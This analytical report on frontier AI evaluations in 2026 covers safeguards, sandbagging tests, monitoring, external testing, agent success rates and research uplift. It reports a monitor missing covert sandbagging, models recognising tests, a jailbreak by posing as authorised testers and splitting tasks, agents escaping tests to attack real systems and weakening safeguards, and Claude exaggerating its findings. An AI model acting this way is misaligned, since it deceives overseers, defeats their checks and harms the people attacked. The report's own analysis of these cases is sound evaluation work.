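OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests from the public more reliably. It refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to get around its refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because OpenAI's fixed test sets use prompts written to defeat its earlier models. Refusals alone also wouldn't stop a persistent attacker. If each such prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried 20 of them would have an 83% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses programs that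 screen conversations for signs of abuse, and applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky.

At launch, the public could use the model for defensive work such as reviewing code for flaws, but not to create attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI gives approved security professionals fuller access through a programme called Daybreak, and continues to monitor them. It acknowledges that the safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing that defenders can use it to find and repair flaws before attackers do.

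The safeguards did not improve steadily from one model to the next. OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models had become worse at resisting such prompts and responded by adjusting what the models refuse, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the newer system card. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, credits OpenAI with reporting this plainly but doubts that the company's monitoring and checks would be enough when it mattered most.

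### The threshold for AI research

GPT-6 Astra did not reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement in September. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model OpenAI has released at that level, while GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach it. Mowshowitz thought GPT-6.2 Astra's rating was unsurprising and praised OpenAI for admitting it instead of looking for a way around it.

The rating is compatible with Epoch AI's finding, in the same month, that GPT-6.2 Astra could not do its employees' work to an acceptable standard. A model can speed up research considerably by writing code and running experiments, even if a person still has to choose the experiments and correct the conclusions.

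### When a model does badly on purpose

A model can deliberately underperform on a test, which is known as sandbagging, but it can't fake a working attack. Sandbagging would therefore matter most for ratings that a model has supposedly not reached, such as Critical in biology.

OpenAI tested whether it would notice a model sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. It told GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and the accuracy of both fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that read their written reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly.

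Both models were following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that either would sandbag without being told to. GPT-6 Astra didn't try to hide its sandbagging when OpenAI merely mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. The result is evidence more about the monitor than about the model's intentions, and it means that a low score on a test of a dangerous ability is now less reassuring than it was one model generation earlier.

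AISI also tested how well GPT-6 Astra could solve competition mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning. The model's 50% time horizon on these problems was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though leaked answers may have inflated the figure. Reading a model's written reasoning is a less effective way to monitor it when the model can work out more without writing.

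Another weakness of tests of a model's behaviour is that the model may behave better when it recognises a test. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time, and so takes similar scores from a newer model as a sign that behaviour has worsened.

### What outside testers can add

Outside organisations test some models before release, but only with the developer's cooperation. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its release and delivered its first findings four days later, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

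One of those findings led OpenAI to change the model. SecureBio reported that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with the separate screening programs switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused all of them. The versions with all their safeguards on had refused every request, so the public would probably not have noticed the weakness, but the fix restored a second layer of protection.

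The table compares the arrangements for GPT-6.2 Astra.

| | OpenAI | AISI, on Zero Energy | SecureBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with the model | Throughout development | 10 to 13 November | 26 October to 13 November |
| Safeguards | On and off | Cyber safeguards off | On and off |
| Results published | 17 November | 1 December | 2 December |

Because AISI turned the safeguards off, its hacking results can support OpenAI's rating but not the company's judgement that the safeguards are good enough.

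A short period of access to a model limits tests of long tasks in particular. Twelve attacks with a median time of 15.4 hours fit into four days if they run side by side, but a run like the 19-day one on MirrorCode would not. For GPT-6 Astra's system card, AISI had too little time to analyze in depth how easy the model is to monitor, and did not complete its tests of the model working as an agent. The software AISI used to access the model also often failed to return summaries of the model's reasoning. Up to 80% of the summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks, which would make it hard for an outsider to check why the model acted as it did.

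OpenAI has a conflict of interest because it sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests, decides whether the safeguards are sufficient and sells the model. Outside testers have a milder conflict because they depend on OpenAI for access. OpenAI's staff also had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication.

The conflict of interest affects some conclusions more than others. There is fairly good reason to believe a Critical rating, because it slows OpenAI down and costs it money, although it also advertises how powerful the model is. The judgement that the safeguards are sufficient deserves more outside checking than the rating, because it allows the company to start selling the model.

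### What governments do with the results

In July 2026, Constantin reported that US federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking the leading models. Secrecy would help prevent the tasks from leaking into training data, which has weakened many public tests. But it would also prevent outsiders from checking the results or comparing them with a company's own.

Any official standard also has to cope with saturation. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index warned that tests meant to last for years were becoming saturated within months, and Zero Energy didn't last beyond its first use. A government that fixed a list of tests in August could easily have found by December that the best models passed all of them. A rule that requires developers to face new tests at regular intervals would stay useful for longer, but it would cost more to run.

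Britain's NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result on the day AISI published it. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh argues that advances in AI models change the risk for every organisation. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency wants organisations to reassess that risk, connect fewer of their systems to the internet, and install security updates within hours.

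The advice about internet connections goes beyond what the test measured, since the models never had to break in from outside. It is still sensible, because attackers can't experiment on a system they can't reach. The advice about updates fits the test more closely, because Zero Energy's computers had received no security updates since September. It is unclear whether newer updates would have stopped the models.

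Many organisations will find it hard to install updates within hours, because they normally check first that an update won't break anything. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Chismon expected AI-enabled attacks to grow as a result, and automated defences to struggle to keep up.

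## Success rates observed in real work and on real networks

Evaluators wrote or chose nearly every task in the tests described so far. Agents also leave records when people use them for ordinary work and when hackers use them to attack real organisations. Such use involves the vague requests, messy code and working alarm systems that most tests lack. But nobody holds the conditions constant, so it is much harder to work out why an agent succeeded or failed.

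### Research tasks at OpenAI

In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI reports success rates for the tasks that people in its research organisation give to coding agents. These people include managers and infrastructure engineers as well as scientists. Another AI agent judges whether each task succeeded. OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, and leaves out those with an uncertain outcome.

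This method is looser than METR's because nobody times a person doing the tasks. Each of OpenAI's time bands spans only a factor of two, and estimates can easily be off by more than that, so many tasks are probably in the wrong band. Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes could also skew the success rate. If a fifth of all tasks had uncertain outcomes and all of those were failures, a reported success rate of 46% would fall to 37%.

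OpenAI released newer figures on 18 November, in a second report with the same main title and an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

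OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better models may not account for the whole rise. Such a change could matter because agents do much better at some kinds of work than others. Between 1 August and 18 October, they succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work and the share of monitoring tasks rose from 10% to 40%, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% with no change in the models.

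According to the September report, researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks. If the tasks within each time band also became harder, the table instead understates how much the models improved.

Requiring no intervention is a demanding standard. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, so counting these as successes more than doubles the success rate. Some interventions probably rescued a failing agent, but a researcher might also step in after changing their mind, or to speed up an agent that would have succeeded anyway. In a benchmark, nobody can interrupt, so an agent that makes a mistake still has the rest of its run to fix it.

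OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This announcement is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day, because the definition allows for human direction and doesn't require the system to succeed every time.

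Researchers evidently find the agents useful despite the failures. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent time a day in mid-August and $2,400 worth in October. Some of that increase came from switching to more expensive models. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. An agent that fails more than half the time can still be worth using if the researcher needs only a few minutes to write the request and check the result.

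Some evidence doesn't depend on the classifier. Researchers at OpenAI now post fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and one team has stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments. OpenAI attributes this to agents that are good at troubleshooting its infrastructure. But high-level planning made up only a very small part of what the agents wrote, and researchers interviewed for the November report still criticised the agents' research judgement.

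### A horizon of minutes

The technology writer Naam (2026) uses these data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue against forecasts that extend METR's trend. Naam compares 80% time horizons on benchmarks with those inside OpenAI and Google. Google's data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a document the company published with the model to describe its abilities and limits.

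Naam estimates the benchmark horizons in this comparison by converting each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a corresponding METR horizon. The table shows how many times longer these and other estimates are than the companies' internal horizons.

| Estimate of the 80% horizon | Compared with OpenAI's | Compared with Google's |
|---|---|---|
| Converted from the index score of the same model | 33 times | 41 times |
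| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress | 111 times | 114 times |
| Converted from the index score of the leading model on 1 September | 133 times | 177 times |

The last row represents a horizon of 26.7 hours, so the internal horizons must be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

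Naam argues that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work because designers need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. METR largely accepts this explanation. Epoch AI's test on its own employees' tasks, in which no model met the standard for staff, is also consistent with it.

### How much of the gap is real

A converted horizon could be wrong, but it can be checked against METR's own results. The 80% horizon is usually about a fifth of the 50% horizon, so METR's 50% horizon of 40 hours suggests an 80% horizon of about 8 hours. The comparison for matching models implies benchmark horizons of 6 to 7 hours at 80%, which is close. The 26.7-hour estimate would require a 50% horizon of more than 130 hours, over three times what METR found. Naam's factors of 33 and 41 are therefore much more credible than those of 133 and 177.

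The choice of 80% also makes the gap look larger. OpenAI's success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, and on a shallow curve, a long way separates the 50% point from the 80% point. METR's formula can be fitted to the two bands in OpenAI's data, using the middle of each band on a logarithmic scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours):

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
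| October 2026 | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

Two points can't establish the shape of a curve, and the 80% figures lie far outside the two bands. Still, the estimate of 16 minutes is close to the 12 that Naam's ratios imply. By this estimate, the 80% horizon hardly changed in seven months, which agrees with Naam, but the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than the 3.6 months METR reported. Whether progress in real work looks slow therefore depends largely on the level of reliability. At 50%, METR's 40 hours is 18 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours, compared with a ratio of about 30 at 80%.

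Errors in the estimated human times probably shorten OpenAI's 80% horizon further, as they tend to do in METR's data.

Some of Naam's critics point to impossible tasks as an explanation for the gap. A researcher may ask for a fix to a fault in someone else's system, or for an improvement that doesn't exist. METR tries to remove such tasks from its suite, but real work includes them. If 10% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon on the remaining tasks would be about 26 minutes. If 20% were impossible, it would be about 44 minutes, and even a perfect agent would only just reach 80% on the full set. Impossible tasks could account for a large part of the gap, but not all of it unless they are very common.

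Delegation also affects the comparison in both directions. Researchers presumably keep some tasks for themselves because they expect an agent to fail at them, so the success rate on all research tasks would be even lower than on the delegated ones, and the gap would be wider. But a researcher who can easily step in has little reason to write complete instructions, which METR's tasks always have, and unclear instructions would lower the success rate on delegated tasks.

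The largest difference between the METR and OpenAI estimates may be whose working time they describe. METR times people new to a codebase, who in one comparison took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates describe researchers who know the company's code, a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours would correspond to 11 to 40 hours for a newcomer. The gap between the two 50% horizons would then shrink from a factor of 18 to a factor of between one and four. The September report refers only to the time "a human would take", so OpenAI's estimates may assume a level of familiarity between the two.

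Existing staff are still the relevant comparison for an employer, and by that standard OpenAI's data support Naam's view. The data are weaker evidence against the forecasts, which depend more on how fast time horizons grow than on how long they are today.

Another reply to Naam is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic has not published comparable data, which Naam criticises as irresponsible. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, weighted by human working time, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Claude itself produced some of the ratings. The 26% can include work in which a person corrected the model, so it can't show whether Anthropic's agents succeed without help more often than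 OpenAI's do.

### A government institute attacks its own cloud

Real networks differ from Zero Energy partly in their use of cloud services. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's staff spent two weeks using several models to attack a copy of its own research platform, which runs on rented cloud computers. The copy contained no real data but had the same settings, detection systems and flaws as the original.

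AISI assumed that the attacker already had the access of an ordinary researcher. The goal was to reach other researchers' data or steal their credentials. The staff tried three methods:

| Method | What the person did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the source code | Asked a coding agent for a security review, then checked its reports | The most reports of serious flaws, many of them exaggerated or not exploitable |
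| Autonomous attack | Built a test environment and let the agent run in it | Found a serious, previously unknown flaw |
| Guided attack | Approved each action and followed up the best leads | Found the same flaw |

The flaw let an ordinary user access other people's work and data without those people doing anything. Exploiting it took five independent steps in sequence. One model found the whole route using less than £150 of tokens, and the entire project used less than £1,000 of tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought routine review would probably not have found it.

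This is better evidence about ordinary networks than a range can provide, because no one had planted the flaw and AISI's engineers had built the platform for daily use. But it doesn't give a success rate, because AISI does not report how many runs failed. AISI also does not report how long a human expert would have needed. It had good reason to publish a striking discovery, while an organisation whose models found nothing might not write about it. AISI's platform is not the only one that models have helped to test. The UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre has published the results of a similar exercise, carried out with AISI.

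The token cost leaves out most of the expense. Reading the source code seemed the cheapest method, but it took the most human time because experienced engineers had to separate the important reports from the rest. Attackers would have less of this problem because they can try the suggested routes and keep whichever one works, while defenders have to assess every report.

The exercise also produced evidence about detection, which the ranges mostly don't. A basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced one flagged some of it, such as repeated attempts to use credentials and unexpected traffic. AISI doesn't report that anyone tried to stop the agent in response, so the result shows that good monitoring can detect such an attack, but not whether a security team could stop it in time.

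### A spying campaign run largely by an agent

In AISI's exercise, the attackers and defenders were colleagues. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes the best-documented early case with a real attacker. Anthropic detected the campaign that September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-backed group. The group directed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

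Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, from mapping networks to sorting through stolen data. The attackers stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack, such as whether to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. They got Claude to cooperate by claiming to be security professionals doing authorised tests, and by dividing the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

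Anthropic did not explain how it calculated its estimate. If it counted actions, the people who chose the targets and made the main decisions may have contributed much more than 10% to 20% of what made the attacks succeed, because actions can differ in difficulty, as the steps of The Last Ones did.

Outside security researchers had other doubts. Anthropic published none of the technical traces, such as internet addresses or file signatures, that would have let other organisations check whether the group had attacked them. Dan Tentler, the founder of a security firm, told Ars Technica that he found it hard to believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. The group mostly used ordinary, freely available hacking tools. Anthropic also corrected its first account, which had reported thousands of requests per second. The correct figure was thousands of requests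 in total, often several per second.

These doubts apply more to the percentage than to whether the campaign happened. Anthropic could see the instructions and the model's actions, which victims almost never can, and it had little to gain commercially from admitting that spies had misled its product. But it did have an interest in showing that its models were powerful and its monitoring effective.

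The report also described how Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. This weakness would hardly show up in a capture-the-flag challenge, where a program rejects a false answer at once, but a real attacker has to check each claim, which limits how much of the work an agent can take over. However, the campaign used models from 2025, and the models that got through Zero Energy were clearly much better at testing their own ideas.

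### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026 some OpenAI agents attacked real systems without being told to. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be taking a hacking test, each isolated from the others. METR's August 2026 investigation found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unapproved message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Benchmarks usually measure one agent, or a team set up by the testers, so they would not have shown that agents could organise themselves on this scale.

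Agents also attacked OpenAI's own network. According to the company, five agents used other agents' work on 19 July to run commands on its research computers and retrieve private grading code. OpenAI responded the next day, after the agents had got some of what they sought, by shutting down the service it uses to run training. It restored the service with much tighter restrictions.

The agents started inside OpenAI's systems with a lot of computing power, and at first they had no need to hide from an outside owner. An ordinary criminal would have few of these advantages. It is hard to tell how much of the result came from the models' skill and how much from weak barriers around the tests.

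Official documents contain more cases, but no success rates. EconoTimes reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped their testing environments. The number of runs is unknown, so the success rate is too. Eighty escapes would be 10% of 800 attempts, but 0.1% of 80,000. OpenAI reported on 20 October that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI while working for the company, rather than during a hacking test.

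Counts of real attacks also miss those that nobody noticed. Anthropic could describe the spying campaign because the group used a model that Anthropic hosts and monitors. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no developer would have had a record of the instructions, and investigators would have had to infer the agent's role from traces on the victims' machines. An organisation with only the basic alarm system AISI tried might never have learned that an agent had been on its network.

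## How much newer models gain over earlier ones, and how much they help people

Records of real use rarely show how much a new model adds, because the people, tasks and budgets change along with the model. To measure this, a tester has to keep other conditions the same and compare the new model's results with those of an earlier model or of people working without any model.

### Comparing two models fairly

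When comparing a newer model with an earlier one, evaluators should give both the same tasks, scaffold and token budget, and keep safeguards either on for both or off for both. Any of these conditions can affect the result as much as the choice of model. For example, a larger token budget alone more than tripled GPT-5.3 Codex's hacking horizon.

Testers who compare a newer model with an older one under the same conditions still have to decide what to keep the same. Using one scaffold for both models isolates the effect of the model, while giving each model the scaffold that suits it best is closer to what a customer gets. Two models with the same token budget can also cost different amounts to run, because companies charge different prices per token.

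The size of the gain depends on the unit used to measure it. Success rates are hard to compare near the top of the scale. A rise from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds of success by 1.5, while a rise from 90% to 99% multiplies them by 11. Step counts and time horizons avoid this problem, but steps differ in size, and time horizons rely on uncertain estimates of how long people take to do the tasks.

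Cost per success is useful once models succeed fairly often. If each run costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, someone who keeps trying until a run succeeds pays *c*/*p* on average. A model that costs $50 per run and succeeds a quarter of the time therefore costs $200 per success, while one that costs $120 per run and succeeds 80% of the time costs $150. The calculation leaves out the work of checking whether a run succeeded, which is trivial for a hacking challenge but not for a research report.

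### From doubling times to yearly growth

A horizon that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year.

| Doubling time | Source of the estimate | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI's hacking tasks, November 2025 | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 7 months | METR's software tasks, March 2025 | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 4.7 months | AISI's hacking tasks, February 2026 | 5.9 times | 34 times |
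| 3.6 months | METR's software tasks, November 2026 | 10 times | about 100 times |

Halving the doubling time squares the yearly growth factor, so a change from 7 months to 3.5 raises yearly growth from 3.3 times to nearly 11. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January 2026 update, calls this change "twice as fast" because it counts doublings. The best guess in the post was that growth would slow down in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. METR's November figure shows no clear slowdown so far.

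These rates imply only a modest gain from one release to the next. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. If both were exactly on METR's latest trend, the newer model's horizon would be about 1.6 times as long. METR's confidence intervals for the best models are much wider than that difference, so the trend over several models is better evidence than a comparison of any two.

Progress may also come partly in jumps. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of faster progress since 2023 in three of four measures, including METR's 50% horizon. Two straight lines fitted those three measures best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump in performance, followed by a trend two to three times as steep. Other curves fitted almost as well, so the data don't establish a precise growth rate.

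### Smooth steps and abrupt completion

If a task counts as complete only when every step succeeds, completed tasks can appear quite suddenly as models steadily improve at single steps. The table applies the product rule to a chain of 32 steps, where the first failure ends the run.

| Chance that one step succeeds | Average number of steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
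| 92% | 10.7 | 7% |
| 94% | 13.5 | 14% |
| 96% | 17.5 | 27% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |

From the top row to the bottom, the average number of steps rises less than threefold, but the completion rate rises fifteenfold. In ten runs, a tester would have a 71% chance of seeing no complete run with a 90% success rate per step, but would almost certainly see several with a 98% rate.

Results on The Last Ones fit this pattern fairly well. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished the attack, and the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten runs, but the average number of steps completed rose only from 16 to 22. At a 30% completion rate, the product rule would predict an average of about 18. The real runs got further before failing, perhaps because the later steps are harder.

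The same arithmetic can't easily explain Zero Energy, where GPT-5.6 Sol never reached the goal and GPT-6 Astra reached it in all 11 completed runs. If the attack also took 32 steps, and the true success rates were 5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 76% for GPT-6 Astra (about the lowest rate its results support), success per step would still have to rise from 91.1% to 99.1%, with a tenth as many errors. The scoring made the change look more abrupt, but it would have been large anyway.

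A single obstacle is another possible cause. If one step requires a discovery that the older model never makes, it never completes the task, however good it is at the other steps. A model that can make the discovery may succeed most of the time. Testers can tell the two explanations apart by checking where the failed runs stop. They would stop at many different points if models improved gradually at every step, but mostly in one place if there were an obstacle. On Cooling Tower, two models got stuck in the same part of the network, which suggests an obstacle.

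### Developers with and without AI

A better agent doesn't necessarily make people more productive. In a randomised controlled trial that METR published in July 2025, experienced open-source developers working on their own projects took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI tools. The tools dated from early 2025, so the result is a poor guide to the effect of current agents.

The developers overestimated the effect of AI on their speed by about 40 percentage points, according to METR (2026), so they must have believed that it had made them roughly 20% faster.

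METR ran into a different problem with its second study and announced a redesign in February 2026. So many developers had adopted AI that the study suffered from selection effects. For example, suppose AI halves working time for half of all developers and cuts it by 10% for the rest, an average saving of 30%. If four in five of the first group refuse to join a trial in which they might have to work without AI, the average saving among the remaining developers is only 17%.

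*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a way to measure how much AI helps engineers without asking anyone to give it up. Engineers would use AI on tasks that other people were timed doing before AI was widely used. The benefit would be expressed in hours of work by an unassisted engineer from 2022. The tasks must be absent from the models' training data, and no engineer should attempt the same task twice.

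In a METR survey published in May 2026, 349 technical workers estimated how much AI tools had changed the value of their work. The median estimates ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. The median estimate for speed was higher, at 3 times. When asked the same question about each date, respondents estimated that AI tools made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

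METR itself is sceptical of the size of these answers, and the trial supports that scepticism because its participants got even the direction of the effect wrong. METR's May review of Anthropic's February risk report also found that a staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 provided little evidence about the risk from automated research, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

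### Three measures of uplift

Even with perfect data, "how much more productive are people with AI?" has more than one answer, because people change what they do once some tasks become cheap. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) separates three measures:

- Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster people can do the work they did before they had AI.
- Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer their current work would take without AI.
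- Uplift in value is how many times more valuable their output has become.

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, give the exact definitions. Let *t*₀ and *t*₁ be the time a task takes without and with AI, and *x*₀ and *x*₁ the number of such tasks a person chooses to do without and with it. Adding up over all kinds of task:

uplift on old tasks = Σ *t*₀*x*₀ / Σ *t*₁*x*₀

uplift on new tasks = Σ *t*₀*x*₁ / Σ *t*₁*x*₁

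METR's example is an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing code changes. A document takes an hour with or without AI. To value the day's work, METR multiplies the number of documents by the number of code changes and takes the square root, so the engineer needs some of each.

Suppose AI cuts the time for a code change from five hours to one. Without AI, the engineer produces 4 documents and 0.8 code changes in a day. With AI, the engineer produces 4 of each. The original output would take 4.8 hours with AI instead of 8, an uplift of 1.67. The larger output would take 24 hours without AI instead of 8, an uplift of 3. The value rises from √3.2 to √16, a factor of 2.24. The table compares this with a milder case in which AI cuts the time for a code change from an hour to half an hour.

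| Measure | Code changes twice as fast | Code changes five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Uplift in value | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Uplift on new tasks | 1.50 | 3.00 |

Uplift in value lies between the other two if people divide their time in the best way and judge correctly how much AI helps with each task. The proof also requires that doubling the amount of every kind of work doubles the total value. METR accepts that the order could reverse in practice. Developers in its own trial wrongly thought that AI sped them up, and people who make that mistake will use AI on the wrong tasks.

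The gap can be very large for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. One of the two researchers began building personal apps with Claude Code once Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in one go. Each app would once have taken months, but it can't have been worth much, or the researcher would have built some earlier. Cunningham and Whitfill think such tasks partly explain why workers report feeling 2 to 10 times more productive while economic growth remains modest.

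This is also a reason to interpret long time horizons carefully. An agent that rebuilds a program in hours instead of weeks gives a very large uplift on that task, but the value of that uplift depends on whether anyone wants the copy.

Estimates for a whole economy face the same difficulty. METR discusses one by Tamkin and McCrory (2025), who found that people regularly use Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cuts the time for those tasks by 80%. A standard formula turns this into a productivity gain of about 17% (0.11 × ln 5). METR suspects the 17% is too high because people choose to give Claude the tasks it speeds up most, such as translating one paragraph, and the fivefold speedup may not apply to the rest of a translator's work.

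### People attacking systems with a model's help

Governments worry about uplift that lets an unskilled person do what previously took an expert. RAND tested for this directly in a randomised trial of people with and without access to a model. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may differ in skill from those who don't.

A trial with 157 participants can detect a large effect but not a small one. If RAND split the participants evenly and about half solved a given challenge, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 16 percentage points. The trial also ended in January 2026, three months before AISI reported the first complete attack on The Last Ones, so it can't show what a novice could do with a model that strong.

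Such models change what the comparison measures. A trial in 2025 mostly tested how well people could use a model's advice. If an agent can carry out the whole attack, a novice only has to give it a goal and pay for the tokens, so the group with access should do at least as well as the agent alone. The benefit to a novice then depends mainly on whether the model's safeguards block the request. An expert gains less in what they can achieve, but may save a great deal of time. In AISI's attack on a copy of its own research platform, the agent found the serious flaw without a person's guidance.

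### Is AI speeding up research at Anthropic?

The productivity of an AI company's staff affects how quickly its next models arrive. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

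Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main public evidence for this estimate is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Analysis of the index | Speed since October 2025, compared with before |
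|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. Most alternative methods fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly before October 2025, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

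Unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible because the more recent internal models, like Mythos Preview, lie above the old trend. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the rate of progress hadn't otherwise changed.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it about 1.8-fold. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and one researcher thought hiring was the biggest cause.

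Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure for their own work. In informal polls on the company's chat system, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treats this as very loose evidence because staff voted with emoji.

A large speedup of researchers may still only double the pace of AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that models improve through both better algorithms and more training compute. If each normally contributes half of the progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If that compute matters as much as their labour, and its supply doesn't speed up, algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour, so tripling its pace takes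 about nine times the labour. Cotra's final estimate is about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner.

The estimated labour speedup depends heavily on the starting figure. Starting from METR's estimate of 1.4 times instead of 2, the same steps give a speedup of only about three times. The apparent match between Cotra's figure of ten and the staff's figure of twelve is therefore weak support for either.

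The amount of code people produce is another indirect clue. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, argues that researchers' total output still more than doubled, if the code is as good and as concise as before, but some of his colleagues disagree. People also take on more Cadillac tasks when code takes less effort to write, so the extra code may be worth less than the old.

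Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers speed up. METR could disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, but not what that evidence was. It also never used the unreleased models itself. Outsiders can check the evidence that Anthropic's index scores probably rose faster, but they have to trust METR on much of the case that AI is the main cause.

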